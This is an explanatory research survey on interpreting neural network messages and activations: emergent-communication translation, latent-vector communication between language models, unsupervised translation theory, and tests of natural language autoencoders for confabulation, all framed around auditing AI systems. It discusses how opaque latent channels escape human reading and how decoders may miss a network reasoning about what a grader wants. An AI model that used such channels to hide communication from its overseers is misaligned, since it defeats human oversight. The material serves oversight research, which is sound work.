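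The simulated person was a simple statistical model that scored how well a set of words fitted a situation, ignoring their order. Its choices matched those of real people 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for birds and driving. With two options, whenever the model's choice differs from a person's, exactly one of them is right. So if the 77 percent also holds for translated messages, real listeners could have scored up to 23 percentage points higher or lower than the model, which means between 0.52 and 0.98 for birds and between 0.34 and 0.80 for driving. The order of the three methods is probably more reliable than the scores, since all three were scored with the same imperfect listener.

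The driving game gave the weakest result, and it is also the game most like the cases that interest auditors, with many steps and several things worth saying. Its score of 0.57 is not far above guessing. Two agents sharing neuralese reached 0.85, so the vectors contained much more about the speaker's situation than the English conveyed. The scores don't show whether the translator chose the wrong phrases or whether none of the available phrases would have worked.

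The researchers also measured behaviour in the driving game by having an agent drive alongside a recording of a person and receive translations of the person's messages. The agent earned an average reward of 1.54 with the belief criterion, 1.49 with the direct method and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two agents with a shared language. The proportion of games completed was similar across the three kinds of translation, at 0.67, 0.67 and 0.64. Because the recorded person couldn't react to anything, the experiment tested only translations from English into neuralese, and not whether a person could drive using English translations of an agent's messages.

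### What the method needs

The translator needs a list of the situations a speaker could be in and the probability of each. In the driving game, a situation consists of a position, a direction, a goal and a road layout, so the translator cannot express anything else the cars might communicate. The agents' messages also depend on their memory of earlier steps, but Andreas and colleagues estimated the probability of a message from the current observation alone. If a car used one vector for "I am still waiting" and another for "I have just arrived", and its observation was the same in both cases, the translator could not give the two vectors different meanings.

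They suggest that the method could apply to any network that encodes its input and then decodes it, by treating the encoding as a message from one half to the other. An activation would then mean whatever someone could infer from it about the input. This is close to Denamganaï's set of claims that hold in every run that could have produced the activation, except that the claims would be probable rather than certain. The method would work for "The user asks about trademark compliance", but it could work for "The network is working out what the grader wants" only if someone had listed that as a possible situation and knew when it occurred, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

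The method also treats speakers as never mistaken, an extreme form of charity. In their talk, Andreas and colleagues start from Davidson's idea that an utterance's truth conditions give its meaning, but they replace truth conditions with the distribution of states in which speakers use the utterance. Suppose that when an agent sends a certain vector, the road is clear 90 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent of the time the agent has overlooked another car. People would say the vector means "clear" and the agent is sometimes wrong, but under the belief criterion it means "probably clear" and the agent is always right. This may not matter much in a game where both players share the reward, but it makes the criterion a poor way to look for errors or deception.

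People also have to play the same game, because the probabilities for English phrases come from transcripts of their play. Without transcripts, a translator could only work from the structure of the messages. For a game with two cars, researchers could buy enough transcripts at 25 cents per player. It is much less clear what the human equivalent of a language model's middle layers would be.

Finally, people need words for the distinctions the agents draw. The translator always returns the phrase with the smallest q, even if every phrase is bad. Reporting q with each translation would show readers when a match is loose, as with the value of 0.69 for "many".

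The value of q can be low even when two messages differ in meaning, if no situation in the sample reveals the difference. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found an example in 2018 in agents that had learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. The agents' internal representations of the images agreed closely but did not capture the categories of the pictured objects. The agents could even play successfully with images of pure noise. Suppose such an agent sends a vector whenever it detects a certain texture, and in the photographs that texture appears only on dogs. The vector and the word "dog" then produce the same belief, so q is zero and "dog" looks like a perfect translation. But the agent would also send the vector for a noise image with that texture, which would show that the translation is wrong. Quine's linguist had a similar problem with the fly that lived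 near rabbits.

*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* describes a consensus that agents in these games tend to develop codes unlike human language unless researchers apply carefully chosen pressures. For instance, the codes often lack reusable parts with their own meanings, such as "red" and "circle" in "red circle".

Even when people choose the distinctions, the agents may not adopt them. In UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a speaker network sees five objects, some of which a rule such as "red and circle" has selected, and sends a vector of 12 numbers. A listener network then labels each object as selected or not. The pair was right 99.56 percent of the time. *Neural Babel* also trained another network to translate the vectors into rules, but it produced exactly the right rule for only 38 percent of the vectors. Counting any rule that selected the same objects raised this to 43 percent.

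The translator caused some of the failures. Only 61 percent of its outputs were well-formed rules, and 71 percent of those selected the right objects. But the speaker received only the objects and the selection, never the rule. If the red objects in a set are also the only circles, "red" and "circle" select the same ones, so the speaker's input did not determine which rule the experimenter had used. Vectors for the same rule were also only moderately similar, which suggests that they carried other information, perhaps about the particular objects.

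### Messages that the listener ignores

The belief criterion depends on what a rational listener could infer from a message, but the actual listener may infer nothing. In 2019, Ryan Lowe and colleagues distinguished positive signalling, where a message depends on the speaker's state, from positive listening, where the listener's behaviour depends on the message. They showed that widely used measures could confirm signalling when there was no listening, as Zhang and Emu (2026) describe in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*

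Suppose a car sends one vector when it is north of the intersection and another when it is south, and the other car ignores both. The belief criterion could translate the vectors perfectly as "I'm north" and "I'm south". That translation would correctly describe what the vectors encode, but not how the cars avoid collisions. The behaviour criterion handles this case better. The other car acts the same whichever vector it receives, so by that criterion the two messages mean the same thing.

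Both criteria are therefore useful to an auditor. The belief criterion is better for finding out what a message contains, and the behaviour criterion can show whether any of that content affected the listener.

### Hidden states passed between language models

Agents in the games of 2017 started with no language. More recent systems use language models that could write to each other in English but exchange internal states instead. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works on such systems published by mid-July 2026. Some methods send activations, and others send the key–value cache, the stored numbers that let a model use information from earlier tokens.

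Skipping text saves the sender from writing a message and the receiver from processing it. It may also preserve information. Liu estimates that one token can convey about 15 bits, while the activation behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits, though a receiver may be able to use only a tiny part of that. The drawback is that people can't read the messages.

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), a small trained adapter rescales the sender's last-layer activations, and the receiving model gets them as part of its input, between two marker tokens. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) uses an autoencoder to separate the agents' states into shared and private "thoughts", but these are also vectors, which the method doesn't put into words.

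Nobody appears to have published a test of an English translation of such messages. One of the closest studies, *HyLaT* (2026), describes a system that mixes text with vectors. It plots the vectors from five datasets, finds that two directions account for 70.5 percent of their variation, and concludes that the vectors encode meaning related to the task. The plot suggests an orderly structure, but it gives no way to tell what any one message means.

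Zhang and Emu tested whether the receiver uses the content of a message by replacing it with one the sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, messages raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B by 15 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so 6.7 points of the gain depended on the right content. On easier arithmetic problems, the overall effect was −1 point, because receiving any message lowered accuracy by about 6 points and having the right content raised it by about 5.

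These samples were small, with 60 competition problems and 100 arithmetic problems for this model, and the arithmetic pattern reversed in a larger model. But on the competition problems, more than half of the average gain came without any information about the problem being solved, so even a correct translation could mislead. Someone who translated a message as "The sender found that the two triangles are similar", and then saw the receiver solve the problem, would naturally credit that information for the success.

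*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) found much clearer effects of content. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and revises it repeatedly, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained a small adapter that compresses one model's state into four vectors of 128 numbers and passes them to another model.

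In one task, the first model knows which of ten slots someone has requested, and the second has a table with a code for each slot. The first model can answer only after it sends a request and the second replies. With the right messages, the first model answered correctly every time. It was right 9.8 percent of the time without messages and never with messages from another example. When the researchers changed the code in the table, the first model's answer always changed to the new code.

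Gazzaev and colleagues conclude that the vectors can be tested for content relevant to the decision without being translated. That is correct, and their experiment also comes close to verifying a translation. The researchers know which code the second model found, so they can translate its reply as, for example, "The code is 417", and the change to the table confirms this. They can do this because the game has a short list of possible messages and they trained the adapter to preserve the requested slot and the returned code. An auditor with an unfamiliar message has neither such a list nor an adapter trained to preserve known content.

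In another of their tasks, each model received one of two scientific facts needed to answer a multiple-choice question. The receiver answered 72.6 percent of the questions correctly without messages, 80.8 percent with the right messages and 46.8 percent with messages from other questions. The content of the messages clearly mattered, but they could have conveyed either the sender's fact or just an answer choice. The second is plausible because training had encouraged messages that preserved the label of the right answer. The difference is like that between "It is raining" and "Take an umbrella". To find out which the messages conveyed, researchers could give the receiver a different question that the same fact helps to answer, and see whether the original message still helps.

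Each criterion suggests a way to test a full translation of such a message. Researchers could give the receiver the English text in place of the vectors and check whether the receiver acts the same way. A false text could pass this test, as "few" does in the lever game, so they could also ask an independent reader to use the text to pick out the sender's situation from several similar ones. The reader should not have trained with the translator, because the two might then share a private code.

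Where people need to oversee the agents, Liu recommends sending a short text along with the vectors and binding the two together. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody has altered either part since the sender produced them, but not that the text translates the vectors correctly, so someone would still have to test the translation separately.

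## Translating a code from its structure alone

The belief criterion that Andreas and colleagues used depends on transcripts of people playing the same game as the agents, and often there are none. A translator then has a collection of messages and a separate collection of English texts, with no record of which messages match which texts. This may still be enough to translate the code, because most ways of turning a code into English produce nonsense. If the code has enough patterns, there may be only one way that produces sensible English.

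### Working out some Welsh

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences and four English ones:

- **Welsh:** *bwytaodd siarc siarc*; *bwytaodd eog bennog*; *bwytaodd siarc eog*.
- **English:** sharks eat salmon; salmon eat herring; sharks eat sharks; herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans).

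Someone who knows no Welsh could reason as follows:

1. *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably match.
2. *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only "sharks" does so in English.
3. *Eog* is the only other animal that appears with *siarc*, so it should be "salmon".
4. *Bennog* appears with *eog*, which leaves "herring".

There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to pair the three Welsh animals with different English ones. Only this pairing turns every Welsh sentence into a sentence on the English list. The list also determines the word order, because if the eater came last, some animal other than a shark would be eating sharks, and no sentence on the list describes that.

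The result is nearly right. *Bwytaodd* means "ate", but nobody could have discovered this from the two lists, because all the English sentences are in the present tense.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to know whether this could work for sperm whales, whose conversations would not match any existing collection of English. They therefore replaced the list of English sentences with a prior ρ, which measures the plausibility of every English text by giving it a probability. A language model could supply these probabilities, perhaps with a prompt describing whales. GPT-3, for instance, gives "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father".

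The theory makes four main assumptions:

- A correct translator *f*★ exists, and it never gives two texts the same translation. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both languages.
- *f*★ belongs to a known set Θ of candidate translators.
- The prior never gives a correct translation a probability of zero.
- The texts *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ are independent samples of the source language.

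The method chooses the candidate *f* with the highest value of ρ(*f*(*x*₁)) × … × ρ(*f*(*x*ₘ)). The chosen candidate's error is the share of source texts it translates differently from *f*★.

How large the error can be depends on how much English the prior excludes. In one model, a random fraction α of all texts, at most half, is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". Suppose a candidate mistranslates a share ε of the texts. Each mistranslation has roughly a chance α of being nonsense, so the candidate gets through *m* texts without producing any with probability of about

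(1 − αε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−αεm)

If there are |Θ| candidates, the expected number of survivors this bad is at most |Θ|e^(−αεm). This falls below a small number δ once ε exceeds ln(|Θ|/δ)/(αm). The theorem has the same form, with larger constants and an extra term. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (6/α) · max(1/*m*, 16/|*T*|) · ln(6|Θ|/δ)

where |*T*| is roughly the number of different texts in the source language.

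For example, suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and specifying one candidate takes 1,000 bits. To guarantee an error below 5 percent, the translator needs about 840,000 texts from a language with at least 13 million distinct texts. If the language had only a million texts, the bound would never fall below 67 percent, however much data the translator collected. A language with more texts is easier to translate in this sense because a wrong translator has more opportunities to produce nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of candidates, no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

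A thousand bits is very little compared with a multilingual translation model that has 5 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the same calculation requires more than 30 trillion texts. Large networks can often be compressed, so the real requirement may be much lower, but the example shows how much the guarantee depends on having simple candidates. The guarantee also ignores the computing time needed to try every candidate, which nobody could do in practice.

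Their second model resembles the Welsh example. The source language has *r* words, English has *n*, and each sentence connects two words. On average, each English word has *d* connections, and α now measures how far the two languages agree about which words are connected. With 99 percent probability, the error is at most a constant times

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) · √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

More sentences reduce the second term but not the first, which falls only if words have more connections or the languages agree more. If α halves, *d* must quadruple to compensate. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial languages, mapping up to nine source words to ten English ones. Translation became more accurate as the source vocabulary grew, even though the number of candidate translations grew too, to more than 3.6 million for nine words.

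### When two translations are equally plausible

The first term remains because a language can contain symmetries. Suppose a code has only the sentences "ka mo", "mo ti" and "ti ka", and the English texts describe the game of rock, paper, scissors.

| Code | If *ka* is rock, *mo* scissors, *ti* paper | If *ka* is scissors, *mo* paper, *ti* rock |
|---|---|---|
| ka mo | Rock beats scissors | Scissors beat paper |
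| mo ti | Scissors beat paper | Paper beats rock |
| ti ka | Paper beats rock | Rock beats scissors |

Both translations make every sentence true, and so does a third, in which *ka* is paper. A million more sentences from this code would only repeat the same three sentences. Choosing between the translations requires a sentence that breaks the symmetry, such as one meaning "Rock is heavy".

A rich language contains many such sentences. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a whale saying that it has just returned from the reef, where there were a lot of sea turtles. GPT-3 gives the correct translation a probability of about 10⁻²². If a translator writes "ocean basin" for the first mention of the reef and also changes "orcas" to "mom", the probability drops to about 10⁻²⁶. Writing "ocean basin" throughout raises it only to about 10⁻²⁵, because that puts the turtles in the basin, where they don't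 live.

It is less clear that plausibility would expose a translation that swapped "user" and "grader", since both want correct answers, read what the network writes, and can be satisfied or disappointed. Even if one translation is more plausible, it may be wrong. English texts about answering questions mention users more often than graders, so the method would tend to translate a network's most common symbol as "user". The method is a numerical version of the principle of charity, and it has the same weakness when a network is doing something unusual.

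The theorem doesn't answer Quine either, because it assumes that one translator is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility of two beings conversing through a faulty translator and both finding the conversation natural. On their definition the translator would still be wrong, but Quine would have asked what fact made it wrong.

### Translating agents' messages about photographs

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate a learned code without parallel text. One agent saw a photograph and sent a message of six symbols, each from a set of 64. The other used the message to pick out the photograph from ten. There were four versions of the game, which differed in how the researchers chose the nine wrong photographs. If the target was a giraffe, these could be:

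- **Random:** any photographs in the collection.
- **Inter-category:** photographs from nine other categories, such as zebras or surfboards.
- **Supercategory:** photographs from the same broad group, such as other animals.
- **Category:** other photographs of giraffes.

The translator started as a language model trained on English. Levy and colleagues then trained it on the agents' messages, so that it represented both languages in one space. In the last stage, it translated messages into English and back, and English into messages and back, and was trained to recover the original. It also learned to repair sentences with missing or scrambled words. The English came from captions for the same collection of photographs, but the translator was never told which caption belonged with which message.

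Round trips alone could not have determined the meanings, because a translation that consistently swaps meanings can still be translated back to the original. Levy and colleagues therefore checked the translations against captions of the photographs the sender had seen. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each photograph had five captions, and only the best match counted towards the score. The CLIP score comes from a separate model that rates how well a text fits an image.

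| Game | Agents' accuracy, ten photographs | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Agents with no training | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Real captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the translations closed 18 to 29 percent of the gap between the untrained agents and real captions. The differences between the games' CLIP scores are smaller than their margins of error.

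The untrained agents are also a rather easy baseline to beat. None of the word sequences in their translations appeared in the training captions, so the translations were probably not readable captions. A fluent caption about the wrong photograph would share some words with a correct caption by chance. It would be more informative to score each translation against the captions of a different photograph and see how far the score fell.

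The individual translations suggest that the method usually finds the right kind of scene but often confuses similar things within it. Even in examples selected for their high scores, the translator described a woman on a tennis court as a man and a truck as a bus. It also added a mouse to the caption for a picture of a laptop. Levy and colleagues think it had learned how long captions usually are and added details to reach that length.

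The same method scored 5.65 on BLEU when applied to Chinese captions, where anyone who reads Chinese can check the translations. It translated a sentence about two zebras walking on grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". Zebras and elephants appear in similar sentences, so one would expect a translator that relies on structure to confuse them.

The scores don't follow the difficulty of the game. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents choosing between giraffes relied on simple features, such as the camera angle or the background, which need only a simple code. Supercategory games produced the most varied messages and the lowest BLEU score, which seems to conflict with the theory that richer languages are easier to translate. But the experiment hardly tests what happens with a complex language, because none of these codes was rich. There are about 69 billion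 possible six-symbol messages, and the agents' messages were only as varied as a set of roughly 110 to 620 equally common ones.

Many messages also had no precise meaning. In a separate check, Levy and colleagues used only photographs with a single labelled concept. For 67 percent of the messages, more than half of the photographs that produced the message belonged to one broad group, such as animals. That share exceeded 90 percent for only 23 percent of the messages.

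Levy and colleagues had captions that the translator did not have, and without them a reader could not have known that the translation had changed the truck to a bus. The translator had also learned English from descriptions of the same sort of photographs, which helped it. Nobody has a similar collection of English descriptions of what a language model computes.

### The shuffle test

If nobody knows what the messages were about, fluent English is poor evidence that a translation is right. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) contains three English versions of a passage in Santali, a language of eastern India. One is about a religion, another about a railway line, and the third about children and wild animals. All three are fluent, but only one is a real translation.

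The shuffle test checks for coherence that a translator could not easily invent. The translator translates each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translations in their original order with the same translations in a random order and chooses the one that reads more naturally. The score is the share of comparisons that the original order wins, so guessing scores 0.5. A translator that makes up each turn separately should also score about 0.5, because its inventions won't connect.

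Paradise and colleagues tested this on languages for which they had reference translations. Fifteen language models translated the first six paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little available text. GPT-5 compared each translation with ten random reorderings of it, judging every pair twice with the positions swapped. GPT-4 separately scored the translations against the English versions of the articles.

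They also had GPT-5 invent ten alien languages. In one, each speaker consists of up to 64 pieces of rock that communicate through tremors. The translators received a full description of each language.

| | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two scores, averaged by translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between the two scores, averaged by language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

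Across the 1,500 individual translations of Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54, so one score accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the noise came from the references, because the English articles were often not direct translations. Even so, the test seems much better at ranking translators than at showing whether a particular translation is right.

Some correct translators would fail this test. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" Their conversation reads equally well in any order, so even a perfect translation would score 0.5.

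Some wrong translators would pass the test. If every turn began with a number and the numbers increased, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly, though anyone who read its output would notice. It would be harder to notice a translator that consistently swapped "mother" and "aunt" in a conversation between whales, because each reply would still follow from the previous remark. A translator could also work out where a turn comes in the conversation, perhaps from its loudness, and invent greetings for the early turns and farewells for the late ones. The language models in the experiments presumably made more ordinary mistakes, so the high correlations don't show that the test would catch any of these translators.

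NLAs would probably pass this test too easily. Their descriptions often quote the input, so a judge could use the quotations to put descriptions of successive activations in order, even if every claim about the network's reasoning were false.

Paradise and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't require playing sounds to animals, which can frighten them and disrupt their feeding. They prove that learning from observations alone can be nearly as good as learning from experiments if observations take far fewer resources. If one observation takes 1/2,400 of the resources of one experiment, a translator that learns from observations can come within about 0.05 of the error of one that learns from experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a quarter of the resources. With a neural network, an experiment may take few more resources than an observation, and the proof then guarantees nothing. Paradise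 and colleagues also say experiments may be especially useful for fine distinctions, unusual content and questions about what would have happened otherwise, which are what auditors most need to know about.

### Matching the vectors of two networks

So far, the method has needed English text with content similar to the code's. Another network's vectors could provide a closer match. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, and embedding models give similar texts similar vectors. Two models may use completely different numbers for the same text, but the distances between texts may be much the same in both. As *mini-vec2vec* (2025) explains, the similarity between "I love your dog" and "I love my cat" should then hardly depend on which model is used.

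Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this shared structure to translate between models without any paired vectors. They took a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, and trained a network to convert one kind into the other through a shared space. Training had four aims:

1. Another network should be unable to distinguish converted vectors from real ones.
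2. A vector that goes into the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
3. So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
4. Texts should be as similar to each other after conversion as before.

To test the result, they converted a text's vector and looked for the closest of 8,192 vectors from the other model. For models built on different base networks, the closest vector was the right one 82 to 100 percent of the time, compared with essentially never without conversion. For one pair of models, they also reduced the number of vectors from one model. Accuracy was 92 percent with a million vectors, 81 percent with 50,000 and 1 percent with 10,000.

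This is good evidence that symmetries like those of rock, paper, scissors are not a serious obstacle to translating the general subject matter of ordinary texts, because if another arrangement of the vectors had fitted equally well, the method would often have found that one instead.

The results were weaker when the models or texts had less in common. For unrelated models and medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Translations to CLIP, which was trained partly on images, were correct at most 35 percent of the time.

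Training was also unreliable. In a test with two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Someone without any paired vectors would have to judge each run by how well it met the four training aims, and a wrong match that met them well would be hard to detect.

The method converts one model's vectors into a second model's. The converted vectors can be linked to English only through the second model, which researchers can run on as much text as they like to collect texts paired with vectors. Jha and colleagues used an existing tool to turn converted embeddings of company emails into text. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that this text revealed information about as many as 80 percent of the emails, but it only had to decide whether the text revealed any information.

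An auditor might similarly match the activations of an unfamiliar network to those of one that researchers understand. But Jha and colleagues expect a shared structure only among networks trained on the same kind of data for the same objective, and their experiments used embeddings of whole texts, not intermediate activations. Also, if the unfamiliar network had a concept that the familiar one lacked, the method would still convert it into some vector of the familiar network, and the auditor would probably read it as something ordinary.

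## Testing translations where the right answer is known

Levy and colleagues could tell that their translator had turned a truck into a bus because they had held back the photographs' captions. To test a decoder of activations in the same way, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. One source is the text that the target network was reading, which shows whether each input-level claim is true. Researchers can also train a network on a fact they choose, such as a secret word that it must never write, and see whether the decoder reports it.

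### True and false claims about the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked an NLA's translations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations against the text to find out which parts a reader can trust. They sorted the claims by specificity into themes (such as Korean dynastic records), named people or works, and details such as quotations. The text supported themes more often than details. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one translation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not name.

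Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA at each of the last ten tokens of a text, and counted how often each claim in the final token's translation had appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources, because the same verbalizer produced all ten translations from activations with nearly the same text behind them, and it could repeat a mistake. Themes probably also recur more than quotations do, so repeated claims may be more reliable partly because more of them are themes.

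During training, the translations became more informative, but their rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. NLAs for three Claude models improved on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83 to 86 percent.

Four months later, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They followed the same recipe on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model acting as a judge split each translation into claims and compared them with the text. The assertion risk, R, is the share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support. The judge also counted writing defects, D, such as unfinished sentences and statements that conflict.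 The researchers combined the two in an index:

I(*t*) = ½ [ R(*t*)/R(0) + D(*t*)/D(0) ]

where *t* is the training step and 0 is the end of the warm start. The correlation between this index and the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

Anthropic's researchers counted only claims that the text contradicts, whereas Lek and colleagues also counted claims that it neither confirms nor contradicts. Under Lek and colleagues' rule, a correct statement about what the network is planning is a confabulation if the text gives no sign of the plan. An NLA that learned to report more such plans would therefore get a worse score.

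The index also combines a measure of truth (assertion risk) with a measure of style (writing defects). Late in training, assertion risk had risen by at most 11 percentage points, or about a sixth of its starting value, while writing defects had roughly doubled or more. Most of the rise in the index therefore probably comes from worse writing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing get worse. So the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, although assertion risk did rise in the open models.

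The remaining difference may come from the networks. The normal NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* was for the same small Qwen model, and its claims also became less plausible during joint training. Using one judge and one definition for both groups of models would show how much the choice of model matters.

Confabulation is common. Assertion risk ranged from 76 to 93 percent for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a Qwen NLA gave three other names, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

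Yet a judge who saw only the translations from these four NLAs could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Lek and colleagues also tested whether translations conveyed more than the topic, using pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge had to say who lent the book, once from the right translation and once from the other text's translation. After the warm start, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right translation as with the other text's. After a few hundred steps of joint training, it was three to eleven times as probable. Part of that increase could be due to the other text's translation becoming more misleading.

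Lek and colleagues then changed the training objective. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single guess, and the best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the text is "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best guess has an expected loss of 2, the same as with no text.

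Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is now useful. Compared with the standard method, Flow-NLA reduced assertion risk from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma and from 81 to 73 percent for Apertus, and its translations were about as informative. Even for Gemma, the best case, the text supported fewer than four in ten claims.

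### Picking the true account out of a lineup

Translations with many false claims could still help an auditor decide between two accounts of what happened. Denamganaï tested this in October 2026 with lineups, each containing one true account of a conversation and several close rivals. He built them from about a hundred real conversations with chatbots:

1. A language model reads the conversation up to the token whose activation the NLA will translate. It writes one or two sentences about the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did or what the assistant did.
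2. A judge reads the conversation and rejects any account that is not correct. It rejected 66 of 400.
3. The first model rewrites each remaining account into as many as eight rivals, changing one or two claims in each. For example, a "reality-shifting" adventure might become a "time-traveling" one.
4. A rival stays in the lineup only if its new words do not occur in the conversation and the judge prefers the true account to it, whichever of the two comes first.

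The last check presents the two accounts in both orders because the judge tended to pick whichever came first. When both accounts were true, it picked the same one in both orders only 28 percent of the time.

A reader then ranks the accounts using the translation, the activation or the transcript. The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. But all the rivals are edits of the true account, and a reader might recognize the original without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation. He called the resulting score the shuffled-evidence floor and measured how far the right evidence took the reader from there towards a perfect score:

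gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A judge reading translations from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.615, with a floor of 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12 percent.

| Reader and evidence (Qwen) | Gain | Gain with the true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Judge reading the translation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor comparing the translation with each account | 17.8% | 2.0% |
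| Probe reading the activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

For Gemma-3-12B, the judge gained about 25 percent from the translations. The paraphrases show that most of the gains for the reconstructor and the probe came from the wording of the true accounts, and only the judge's gains remained statistically significant.

Readers did much better when the other accounts in the lineup described different conversations. Most gained between 58 and 74 percent using Qwen's activations or translations. This fits Anthropic's finding about themes and details, since a theme is usually enough to tell two conversations apart but not to tell a true account from a slightly altered copy.

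The gains could be low even if the NLA translated well, because each translation came from a single activation near the end of a conversation, and that activation may have held few of the details. The probe was trained to predict a numerical summary of the transcript. The exact summary would have given a gain of 81 percent, or 60 percent with paraphrases. The probe's gain was far lower, so much of the detail was either missing from the activation or hard to extract. An auditor would normally read translations from many positions, which might recover more detail.

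The judge's near-perfect result with the transcript is also partly due to step 4, which removed rivals that a judge with the transcript might accept. But a small model that only checks whether one text implies another, and was not used to choose the rivals, still gained 63 percent from the transcript. It gained 7 percent from the translations, which was not statistically significant.

Other decoders did no better. For Gemma, the judge gained 19 percent with text from an activation oracle and at most 7 percent with text from the logit lens. The oracle's only prompt was "Describe this text", so the test doesn't show how well it would have answered a question about the disputed detail.

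### Why the transcript is a ceiling

No translation could have beaten the transcript in these lineups, as Denamganaï proves in his Proposition 3.7. Let T be the transcript, *h* the activation, Z the translation and Y the answer to an input-level question. The transcript settles the answer, so Y = g(T) for some rule g. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits, and I(Y; X) for how much of that uncertainty X removes. Then

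I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; *h*) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

The equality holds because the whole transcript determines Y. The network computes the activation from the transcript, using weights that are the same for every conversation, so the activation cannot contain any information about Y that is not in the transcript. The verbalizer works only from the activation, so its translation cannot contain more information about Y than the activation does.

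Suppose half the conversations in a collection are about trademarks and half are about copyright. Identifying a conversation's topic takes one bit of information, and the transcript supplies all of it. If the activation supplies 0.6 bits, the translation can supply at most 0.6. The proposition also gives I(Y; Z | T) = 0, so the translation adds nothing for someone who has already answered the question from the transcript.

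The proposition is about how much information is present, not how easy it is to use, so a short translation may still save a reader from reading a very long transcript. An input-level test can expose a poor decoder, but it can't show that a good one reveals anything an auditor couldn't have learned from the transcript. Showing that requires a question the transcript leaves open, such as whether a hint caused the network's answer, which Denamganaï also tested.

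### Whose knowledge is in the translation?

Suppose a network processes a text about the United States, and a decoder with access to the network's activations correctly outputs that the country's currency is the dollar. The network may have been representing the dollar, or the decoder may have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it from the network's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

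In their first control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations. They compared its answers with those of two decoders on six kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. One decoder was trained to answer questions about activations, using the method that activation oracles later extended. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a prompt for a model without that training.

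| Average share correct | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input text and question, no activations | 64% | 68% |

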